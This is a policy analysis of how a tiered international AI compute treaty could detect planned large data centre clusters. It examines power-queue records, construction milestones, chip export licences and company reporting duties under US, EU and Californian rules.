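A cluster can't run without power, so a secured supply is strong evidence that it will open. A request for power is very weak evidence. For example, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, keeps a queue of large users who want to connect. On 1 April 2026, its chief executive told state senators that the queue held about 410 GW, about 87% of it for data centres (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The grid's record demand was about 85 GW.

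If the treaty counted all of those requests, planned compute in Texas alone would exceed 300 million H100-equivalents, assuming Abilene's ratio of compute to power. That is about 20 times the world total at the start of 2026.

ERCOT's monthly report for April gave a somewhat higher total, 445.8 GW of requests up to 2033, and split it by stage. The figures are from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*:

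| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

ERCOT bases the last row on the highest consumption it has observed. The shares are not completion rates, because many requests are recent and have had no time to advance. But a treaty body would have little to check for the 72% without studies. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that an ERCOT vice president told the board that ERCOT often has only minimal information about these projects.

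Texas has tried to discourage grid connection requests that aren't serious. Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency. GovTech reports that the law covers users of 75 MW or more by default.

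The site-control test removes applicants who have no land, but the minimum fee is less than 0.002% of what Norland's site would cost. Large users in Virginia who sign contracts from January will have to commit for 14 years and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $240 million for a 160 MW site. A developer who has pledged that much is far more likely to build.

ERCOT's large-load queue shrank slightly in February and early March, when developers cancelled some projects, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). It then grew from about 410 GW at the start of April to 474 GW in June, although Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after Senate Bill 6. These figures aren't a fair test of the law, because in April ERCOT (2026) still listed the work of implementing the law's cost-recovery and connection rules as not started.

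ERCOT is also changing how it studies requests. Under the old process, a late study could show that large grid upgrades were needed, and a developer who had already spent billions would have to start again. ERCOT now plans to take a snapshot of the projects that meet strict tests of maturity, study them together and divide the available power among them, as CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* explains. By August, ERCOT (2026) had found 150 projects provisionally eligible to enter the first batch as established demand.

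Abbott also ordered an audit of more than 400 data centre projects, and 95% of them have answered ERCOT's questions. The findings are due on 10 December. As of 3 December, only six projects were willing to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought many objected to giving their exact location, which a treaty body would need.

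The duplicate rule in Texas's Senate Bill 6 is worth copying and extending across borders. Texas asks only about requests inside the state, but a developer could have applications for the same cluster in several countries. A treaty could require each developer to list them all, so that one cluster isn't counted in two countries.

A treaty can't rely on grid records alone. According to Rystad Energy, about half of the capacity planned in Texas will be at sites that generate at least some of their own power. For these sites, the equivalent evidence is a final air permit, a fuel supply and generators that the developer has bought or installed.

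### Groundbreaking and build times

Visible construction is the first milestone that outsiders can check without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first land clearing or building work that appears in satellite images or permits. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds can hide the site. Sharper images are available only sporadically. An error of a few weeks in the start date matters little if construction takes a year or more.

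In its 2025 sample of large American sites, Epoch AI found that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. Much of this range was a forecast, since the five sites that Epoch AI named were not due to pass 1 GW until 2026, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July 2026. In September Oracle told investors that six of the site's eight buildings were complete, which comes to 618 MW of IT power, or at most about 870 MW with cooling. According to Kern, Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, but Oracle hasn't confirmed this. The site therefore missed the forecast by at least three months and took about two and a half years from land clearing to the last building.

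But a state can cross a tier threshold long before its new site reaches 1 GW. Abilene's first building alone held more compute than Norland's threshold. Norland would need only 70,000 more chips to cross it, or about 56 MW at Abilene's ratio. That is slightly more than the first 50 MW DataOne built in New Jersey, which it had planned to finish in four months. It took ten or eleven, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast.

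These build times are too short for the treaty in the earlier example, which needed 18 months of warning, half of them to bring the new duties into force:

| Case | Build time | Against 18 months | Against 9 months, if laws are already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first building | 16 months | 2 months short | 7 months to spare |
| New Jersey, first 50 MW | 10–11 months | 7–8 months short | 1–2 months to spare |
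| Fastest completed frontier build | 4 months | 14 months short | 5 months short |

The other parties should worry about projects that finish on time or early, since a late one gives them more time. If states pass the upper tier's laws when they join, a trigger at groundbreaking gives enough warning in the first two cases but not in the third. Developers can also save time by converting an existing building, as xAI did with a warehouse for Colossus 1, and then there may be no groundbreaking to see.

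Most projects that reach serious construction seem to open, though often late. Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition rarely slows a funded project that is already under way, but often stops one that is still only planned. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. By February 2026, the developer QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that capacity was still under construction, although QTS had committed to opening that portion by the end of 2025.

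Cleared land alone is becoming weaker evidence of future compute. Developers increasingly break ground even though less power is available, so their projects take longer to finish, according to a report by the property firm CBRE described in *Data Center Projects Outstrip Power Supply, CBRE Says* (Beck, 2026). Cloudburst had not started the shell of its first 50 MW phase about seven months after groundbreaking. A treaty should require foundations or a steel frame before a state moves up a tier, because these cost more than earthworks and are harder to mistake for another kind of project. This would shorten the warning by some weeks or months.

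### The finished shell

By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network. If images still show no cooling or power equipment after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones its estimate until that equipment appears.

Cooling equipment is often the better sign of an opening date. In New Jersey the shell went up fast, but the cooling for the second 25 MW was still not in place in mid-December. Core Scientific, a data centre operator, planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, partly at a campus in Denton, Texas. In late October, satellite images showed several buildings there without chillers, the machines that cool the water for the computing halls. SemiAnalysis concluded that the company would miss its date.

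When the shell is finished, the developer has paid for most of the land, building and power supply but may not have paid for the chips, which make up most of the cost of a site. It could still send the chips to another country or lease the building to someone with less demanding computers. Chip orders and licences can help show whether it is likely to do either.

Five months is long enough to install monitoring equipment if the inspectors already have legal access, but not to negotiate that access from scratch. The treaty also needs to define when the period ends. Some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when the chips are online. The treaty should use whichever comes first, because a hall that draws power may have chips running before the company says so.

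### Choosing milestones for each purpose

No single milestone gives both long warning and good evidence, so a treaty does better to combine several. Knuhtsen and colleagues use three to separate serious projects from speculative ones: secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. A project usually leaves the riskiest phase once it has two of these, and preferably all three. Amazon's Ashburn site had land but lacked the approvals, and Project Jupiter lacked both final air permits and a workable gas supply, so a treaty that required all three milestones would have counted neither project.

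An announcement should only prompt questions. The other parties could ask the host state who owns the land and where the power will come from, and the state would stay in its tier whatever it answered.

Land, permits and a secured power source are together enough evidence for provisional status, a temporary classification that carries limited duties until the developer builds or abandons the cluster. Power should count as secured if the developer has a signed connection agreement backed by a financial commitment, or generators with a permit and fuel. The state should prepare for inspections at this stage.

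A state should graduate to the higher tier when outsiders can see foundations or a frame at a site that has secured power. By then the developer is spending large sums, and the evidence no longer depends on what the host government publishes. If construction starts before the power agreement is signed, as at many recent sites, the state would stay in provisional status until the agreement is signed or generators arrive.

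A finished shell with cooling equipment and a power supply should count even without permits or declarations, because by then five months or less may remain. This would also catch states that hid the earlier steps.

The announcement in March would not change Norland's status. Suppose the building permit and a power contract came eight months later, foundations appeared two months after that, and the site opened on time. Norland would enter provisional status 16 months before the opening and graduate 14 months before it. If the financing collapsed in the first eight months, Norland would never have left the lower tier. If the site went ahead, 16 months would be enough time only if Norland had passed some of the upper tier's laws when it joined the treaty.

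A warehouse conversion would go through these steps much faster. Its shell already exists, so it would count as soon as cooling and power equipment arrived, perhaps only weeks before the first chips ran.

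## Chip orders and export licences as the trigger

When a developer converts an existing warehouse, the chip purchase may be the only large step that outsiders could learn of months ahead. Outsiders can also tell from the chips how much compute a building will hold, which they cannot tell from permits or foundations. Both are reasons to move a state to the higher tier when the chips are licensed for export or delivered.

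### From order to installation

A developer orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia, or finished servers from a company that builds them. When demand exceeds supply, the designer decides which customers get chips and when. If the exporting country controls such chips, the exporter then needs a licence. The chips often pass through a server factory in a third country before they reach the site, where the operator installs them in racks and connects them.

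| Step | Who holds the record | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer and seller | Depends on the contract, usually secret |
| Allocation | Chip designer | Depends on demand |
| Licence | Exporting government | Varies; in 2025 the US aimed to approve trusted companies in 30 days |
| Shipment | Exporter, carriers, customs on both sides | Usually days or weeks |
| Installation | Data centre operator | About three months for Abilene's first building |

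A chip export licence requires more commitment from a buyer than a place in the Texas power queue. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025, required a purchase order with every licence application for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, would generally license no more chips than the order listed, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). But the order could be conditional on approval, so a buyer could still withdraw.

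### Better evidence, less warning

At Norland's new site, computing equipment would account for about $4 billion of the $6 billion cost. A company that has paid for the equipment is unlikely to leave it uninstalled, whereas a company with an empty hall could still lease it out. Chip records also list the model and number of chips, so a treaty body can calculate the compute directly instead of estimating it from the site's power capacity.

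A building is better evidence than a chip order of where compute will be located, because a company with sites in several countries can redirect its chips before they ship and move them afterwards.

Ch

ip orders give less warning than construction because developers have little reason to take delivery early. A chip without power earns nothing while newer models come onto the market. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI dates land clearing to October 2023 and first operation to June 2025, 20 months later. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, assume that Huawei's chips take four months from sale to deployment. On that assumption, a trigger at the sale would have given a fifth of the warning that land clearing gave.

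Four months is also too short for the example treaty, which needs nine months when states have passed their laws in advance. A trigger at the chip order could come much earlier, but it would depend on a private contract that the buyer and seller can change.

Requiring notice before shipment recovers some of the lost time. The Diffusion Rule would have let certain trusted companies build data centres in many countries under one approval if they notified BIS of each new location 180 days before any chips went there. If installation then took three months, as at Abilene, the notice would come about nine months before first operation, which is just enough. The United States never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether developers could have kept to that schedule.

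Large sites also receive their chips in batches. A licence for the first 50,000 chips would bring Norland's count to 80,000, below the threshold, although the company planned to install 150,000 more. For some exports under a simplified procedure, the Diffusion Rule's text required applicants to state the cluster's total computing power "once the cluster is complete". A treaty that uses licences should require the same.

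### The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule put countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could obtain advanced chips there with few limits. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Every other country had a chip quota for 2025 to 2027.

The quotas were in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, which gives these approximate equivalents:

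| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with assurances from its government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, third quarter of 2026 | 3.48 billion | 220,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

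Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would deny further applications. Its government could as much as double the quota by giving the United States assurances. A tiered treaty would instead let the country keep buying but attach obligations to the extra chips. In both cases, a quantity of compute determines when the host government has to make commitments.

The quota was a poor measure of the compute in a country. BIS would have counted the chips it licensed, whether or not they arrived, and ignored any exported before 2025. Chips bought by approved companies did not count against the quota either, so an approved company could have built Norland's 200,000-chip site by late 2026 without using any of it. If Norland had also imported its first 30,000 chips before 2025, its official count would have been zero even though it had 230,000 chips installed.

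The rule's country groups were also fixed lists, so buying chips would not have moved a country from one group to another. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department has since called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules, 200K+ Units Need Investment* (2026).

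### The draft of March 2026

The department's next attempt was broader in one respect. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a draft that would require companies to get US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, including those to allies. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes the draft's licensing steps as linked to planned computing capacity, which brings it close to a forward-looking trigger.

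The thresholds come from press accounts of the draft and refer to Nvidia's GB300 chips:

- Up to 1,000 chips, exporters would have a quick review. They could qualify for an exemption if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into large clusters.
- Buyers seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their government.
- Above 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country, the host government would have to take part in the approval. The United States would agree only for allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure.

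The accounts differ on when inspections would start. TrendForce, relaying Reuters, says on-site visits by US officials would start at close to 200,000 chips, while Tom's Hardware says medium-sized installations would have to accept them.

The top threshold is about 200,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents at about 2.5 per chip. Norland's new site would need only 80,000 of these chips, so it would not reach the threshold. Because the threshold applied to each company separately, three companies could also have installed 150,000 chips each in the same country without reaching it.

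The main reported objection was cost. Earlier licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required them to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Tom's Hardware noted that applying the same condition elsewhere would effectively double the cost of a cluster. The draft went to other agencies for comment in late February and disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker in March. A US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

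### What applies in December 2026

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and replaces its worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It sets no national quotas and has no steps for larger purchases.

Some requirements depend on the destination. Legal 500 counts about 40 countries for which exporters already needed a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as additions. Holland & Knight also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

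An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau, China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them.

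A treaty that relied on US licences would now have none to use for many of the countries it had to classify. Even in Malaysia, purchases by American companies are generally exempt from the licence requirement, though the exemption still creates a record because it requires reports. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipient must file these reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says instead that the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must file them.

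The United States has published, dropped, drafted, withdrawn and rewritten its conditions for chip exports in less than two years. If a treaty had used a US licence as its trigger, each change would have altered which states could move to a higher tier. The treaty should define its own trigger, such as the delivery of chips above a set total, and use national licences only as evidence of it.

### Chips made at home

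No export licence covers the Huawei chips at Horinger, because Huawei supplies them inside China. Cottier and Bye estimated their number from satellite images. They calculated each building's power from its cooling equipment, then assumed that the building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

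This interval includes Norland's threshold of 100,000, so if Horinger were a country's only site, outsiders could not tell which tier the country belonged in. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Horinger would cross the threshold in December 2026, when another building should bring it to 104,000. Satellite images showed that building under construction in February 2025, almost two years earlier. The construction revealed well in advance that the site would grow, but only Huawei's delivery records could show by how much.

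Another Chinese cluster became known through a leak. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, says that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives the speed of each chip as 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 160,000 of them would equal about 81,000 H100s. American export records would not show this cluster either.

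This gap hardly matters for deciding China's own tier. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or almost seven times Norland's threshold. Huawei exports only limited volumes because it cannot meet demand in China. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to limit production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

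The gap would become more serious if Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers, since China's government would then hold the licence records. Suppliers outside China may also know something about Huawei's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) points to stockpiled chip dies and continued production by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

### Smuggled, old, resold and rented chips

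If chips licensed for Malaysia are smuggled into China, for example, Malaysia's total will be too high and China's too low. The November rule cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries it adds.

Under the Diffusion Rule, some companies applying for approval had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggests measuring ping times, the time a signal takes to travel to and from nearby secure servers. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested, and a chip that is offline sends no reply at all.

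Chips bought before the treaty may have no licence, so the treaty body would have to add deliveries to its inventory of existing chips. A resold chip should also stay in a country's count until another country confirms that it has arrived. The Diffusion Rule let approved companies subtract from their allocations any chips they had lost, moved or sold, although they had to account for them in their reports. If a treaty copied this, a state could lower its count by having a company sell its chips to another company in the same city.

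Compute rented from another country leaves no record at the border because only data crosses it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November rule, found that there was no limit on how much advanced US compute a Chinese customer could rent through the cloud. As far as its author knew, cloud providers did not report these amounts to the US government.

The November rule covers part of this gap, including chips that operators have already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs authorisation if it starts using such chips to serve a Chinese company above the limit. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Licensing records could help a treaty count compute towards the user's state. But the rule would not apply if a French company rented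 all of Norland's new site.

### Tracking every new chip

Many of these gaps would close if a treaty body tracked each chip from the factory to its final site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this would be technically sufficient to control new AI chips today. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used to print the chips.

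The scheme would track each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and would normally forbid transfers to places outside the system. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. The scheme would work about as well for small clusters as for large ones, because it tracks individual chips rather than relying on finding buildings. If it worked, the parties would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

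Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would inspect chip factories. Without inspections, a register depends on what the manufacturer declares. This matters most for Huawei's chips, because checking Huawei's output would mean admitting foreign inspectors to factories in China.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge tracking to be sufficient on technical grounds only. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which they say may limit tracking more than technical ones, or how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. They also leave out consumer graphics chips.

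Tracking chips would not give much more warning than export licences do. A chip enters the tracking system when a factory makes it, and the maker may not yet know which country it will go to. The treaty body would therefore learn that the total supply of chips was growing some months before it learned which states' compute would grow.

### Supplier states and buyers' declarations

If a treaty counts export licences towards a state's planned compute, the states that issue them can influence when other states move to the higher tier. The United States could keep Norland in the lower tier by refusing it chips, although this would also limit Norland's compute. It could move Norland up by approving a large order, even if the buyer never completed the purchase. Chips that go from an American company to an American data centre need no export licence, so the country with the most compute would have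 the fewest licences on record.

Supplier governments also have other interests. Bloomberg wrote that the March draft would give Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI facilities, and on what conditions. A state might reasonably refuse to let the same office decide its treaty obligations. A supplier could also keep its records secret, leaving the other parties unable to check a classification.

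Buyers could declare their deliveries instead. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved companies to report twice a year on the chips they had bought and installed at each site, including chips that had arrived but were not yet running. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such declarations do not need the supplier's consent and can cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

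A state's own reports of its chips are weaker evidence, because a state that wants to stay in the lower tier has a reason to leave chips out. Reporting twice a year is also too slow. The Diffusion Rule's reports were due on 1 February and 1 August, so chips that arrived on 2 February would first appear in August. If installation took three months, by then the cluster would have been running since May.

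It would be better for sellers and buyers both to declare each large delivery to the treaty body rather than to one government, in advance where possible. Matching declarations would be enough to count the chips. If they did not match, inspectors would visit the site before anyone changed the state's tier. A supplier could not then move a state up with a licence alone or block its classification by staying silent, and a buyer that hid a delivery would risk exposure.

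This check fails when the buyer and the seller answer to the same government, as at Horinger. The other parties then still need satellite images and site inspections.

Chip deliveries to Norland's new site would come too late to set its tier, because the foundations would already have triggered Norland's move to the higher tier. Deliveries would matter more if Norland converted a warehouse or upgraded its existing chips, since neither project starts with foundations.

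## Reporting duties for planned clusters

A developer knows about its planned cluster long before a satellite can photograph the foundations or a supplier ships the chips. States could require companies to report their plans and then pass the information to the treaty body. The United States started to build the domestic part of such a system in 2023.

### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of powerful general-purpose models would report on their training, security and safety tests. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would report doing so, along with the cluster's location and total computing power.

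The department was to decide which clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The machines only had to be connected "transitively", so if A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, then A and C belonged to the same cluster.

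The order set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify the numerical precision or whether to count sparsity. Reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 50,500 at 8-bit, or 25,300 at 8-bit with sparsity. If Norland's existing 30,000 chips are H100s, they would exceed the threshold only on the last of these readings.

The order covered planned models more clearly than planned clusters. Model developers had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training. "Developing" a cluster could include building one, but the word "available", used for a cluster's computing power, suggests chips already installed. Section 4.2 did not require companies to report an opening date or a final size. A company with a half-built hall might have complied by reporting its location and a computing power of zero.

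The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model. Such reports could help a treaty count rented compute towards the customer's state, but they would omit customers that had reserved capacity without having a training run to carry out.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

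BIS began with a survey in January 2024, which it later called a pilot. It sent the survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models, so a company that only built clusters for others might not have received it. In September BIS proposed a rule that would make the reports regular. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets this timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
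|---|---|
| Notice of activities planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to BIS's follow-up questions | 30 days |
| Correction of an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days |
| Confirmation of no activity | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

The rule changed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It also excluded sparsity from the calculation, which removed the lowest of the three readings, but it still did not specify the precision.

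A networking test works poorly for planned compute. If Norland's developer divided its 200,000 chips into five blocks of 40,000 and joined the blocks with slower links, none would reach the threshold at 8-bit precision. Builders install the network late, so nobody could check the design until shortly before the site opened. The owner could also replace the slow links afterwards.

The confirmations of no activity are worth copying. A company that stays silent about a cluster can later claim that it misunderstood the rule, but a company that denied its plans in writing has made a false statement. However, only companies that had already filed a notice would have to confirm under the rule, so a company building its first large cluster could have said nothing.

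The follow-up questions would have been less useful to a treaty. BIS's list of topics covers model training, the ownership and protection of model weights, safety test results, and other information about model safety or national security. It doesn't mention a cluster's power supply, chips or construction schedule, although BIS could have added questions about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) explains this focus. The Commerce Department wanted to assess what American AI could do for defence, and it was interested in clusters mainly because they indicated who could train a powerful model.

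BIS expected the reports to take little work. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that answering would take new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company spending $6 billion on a site like Norland's.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not finalized the rule, so the quarterly notices had not begun. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the Defense Production Act, the law that lets the president demand such information from industry. A later administration could propose a similar rule without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

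### Six months of plans against a year of building

Quarterly notices with a six-month horizon give between three and six months of warning. A company would report an activity planned for 15 October in its April notice, but it could wait until July to report one planned for 16 October.

The value of this warning depends on what the activity is. The rule covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. If developing starts at groundbreaking, the notice comes before construction and the whole build time is added to the warning. If a company only develops a cluster when it installs the chips, the notice comes a few months before the site opens:

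| Case | Build time | Warning if developing starts at groundbreaking | Warning if it starts with the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first building | 16 months | 19–22 months | About 6–9 months |
| New Jersey, first 50 MW | 10–11 months | 13–17 months | A few months more than 3–6 |
| Fastest completed frontier build | 4 months | 7–10 months | A few months more than 3–6 |

The figure for Abilene in the last column allows about three months for installation. The example treaty needs nine months of warning if states have already passed their laws. On the first reading, the notice is early enough in two cases and possibly in the third. On the second, it would be just early enough for Abilene at best.

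BIS probably meant the first reading, because its commentary mentions companies "in the process of developing" clusters. But the rule doesn't define the word, and a company that wanted to delay its notice could argue that an empty hall is not yet a cluster. A treaty should therefore state that construction counts.

The rule doesn't define "plans" either. Suppose a company has options on land in three countries, has asked for power in two and has not decided where to build. It could deny that it has a plan until its board approves a site. The rule does define "knowledge", by reference to US export law, to include awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but the reporting duty doesn't use the word. If a company had to report every cluster it knew, in this sense, that it would build, it could not wait for final approval before reporting.

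A treaty could tie the reporting duty to dated acts, which would avoid arguments about what a company intended. A developer that controls a site could have to report the site once it applies for a building permit, asks for a large power connection, or signs a contract for construction or chips. In each case another organisation holds a copy of the document. Many of the reported projects would never be built, as with projects in the Texas power queue. That matters much less for a report than for a change of tier, because declaring a doubtful project does not add to a state's duties.

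### Companies and territory

BIS's rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and organisations set up under US law, including their foreign branches. The cluster's location would not have mattered. An American company would have had to report a cluster that its branch was building in Norland, but a foreign company building one in Texas without setting up an American subsidiary would not have had to report it.

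This is backwards for a treaty that sorts host states into tiers. If Norland copied the definition, the foreign company with 200,000 chips on the way might not have to tell Norland's government anything. The host state needs a reporting duty that covers every large site on its territory, whoever owns it.

Reporting by company is still useful as a second source. At Sines, Portugal would declare the site, Britain would declare that Nscale owns the chips, and the United States would declare that Microsoft uses them. If Portugal left the site out, the other two declarations would reveal it. The check would be weaker for a state-owned cluster with no foreign owner, supplier or tenant.

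Reports to one government also don't automatically reach the other parties. The Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from disclosing the information it collects from companies unless the president determines that keeping it secret would harm national defence. American officials could have received accurate notice of every planned cluster and still been unable to send a routine list to a treaty body. The treaty would have to require each state to pass laws allowing the transfer.

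Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the Commerce Department issued regulations for companies. A compute treaty could work the same way, with companies reporting to their government and the government answering to the other parties. The state should be responsible for omissions it could have discovered from its own permits or power records, because otherwise it could blame the company for every missing site.

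### Duties based on foresight in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act ties reporting to what a developer knows about a model. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and include the information needed to show that the requirement has been met.

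Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the reasoning behind this duty. Training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before training ends that the model will cross the threshold. The argument is stronger for a cluster, because its developer has to arrange land, power, buildings and billions of dollars before the first chip runs, and should already know by then how large the cluster will be.

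A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s performs 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a provider that learned it would cross the threshold only when training started could finish before its two-week deadline for giving notice. The same deadline matters little for a site that takes a year or more to build.

A provider can also send arguments against the classification with its notice. A treaty could allow the same for doubtful projects. Norland would have to declare the site but could add that the company had no financing yet, and the other parties could take this into account.

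California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute that the developer "intends to use", but only once training has started. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't create a register of clusters.

The same combination would suit phased campuses. Once a developer starts building the first hall, it would have to declare the campus's full intended size. Meta, for example, would declare all 5 GW planned for Hyperion. Only the phases within the horizon would count towards the state's tier, but the other parties would know how much more might follow.

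Some of the reporting duties introduced or announced in 2026, such as those for chips in Malaysia, start only when the chips are bought or imported. These reports would help count the chips that have arrived but would give little notice of a new site.

### Registration in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes states responsible for declaring clusters to an international body. Each state would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

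The definition of a cluster is harder to evade than BIS's. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on the same task. Norland's five blocks of 40,000 chips would be one cluster because they share a site.

The international body would learn of new facilities through their chips. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and the body would have to approve the move, which inspectors could watch. The body would also track newly made chips until they are installed. The article that creates the register does not require notice of construction, so a state could build an empty hall for 200,000 chips without declaring it in the register.

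This is reasonable for the draft's purpose, because the draft would apply the same limits everywhere and an empty building could not move a state into a higher tier. A tiered treaty would need earlier notice. If notice came 14 days before the chips moved and installation took three months, the other parties would have about three and a half months to bring in Norland's new duties. Even under the well-prepared version of the example treaty, that takes nine months.

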